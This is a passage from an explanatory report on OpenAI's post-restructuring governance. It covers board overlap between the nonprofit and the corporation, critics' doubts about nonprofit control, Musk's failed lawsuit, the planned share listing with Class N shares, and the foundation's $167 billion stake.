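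These written powers are stronger than many critics expected, but the people who hold them are not very separate from the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that every current member of the nonprofit's board would also serve on the corporation's board, some of them as observers. Delaware required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who served only on its board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the corporation's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, who had earlier co-written the criticism that coverage of the firing neglected the charity, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called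 the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

November 2023 is the obvious counterexample to Weissman's claim, but it offers little reassurance because the board's attempt to remove Altman failed. Most of the reasons it failed remain under the new agreements. Employees still own equity and can still resign together. Microsoft's position has changed more. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. A future board could therefore look for other suppliers, but in the same deal OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

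### Musk's defeat and the planned share listing

Musk sued again in federal court in August 2024, and by the time of the trial he was seeking $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. In Fortune that day, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the trial had focused on the wrong question. He summed up the 2023 crisis as "The capital won" and doubted that any corporate form could protect a mission by itself. He wanted courts to examine whether an AI company's board followed a serious process when it set safety policy, much as they already do when a board sells the company.

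Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork towards selling shares to the public, Scripps News reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Public investors would face a version of the arrangement that frustrated Microsoft in 2023. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share lets the foundation control the corporation's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake.

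For now the foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on that stake. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If its safety committee halts a major release, the foundation could lose billions of dollars it had planned to give away.
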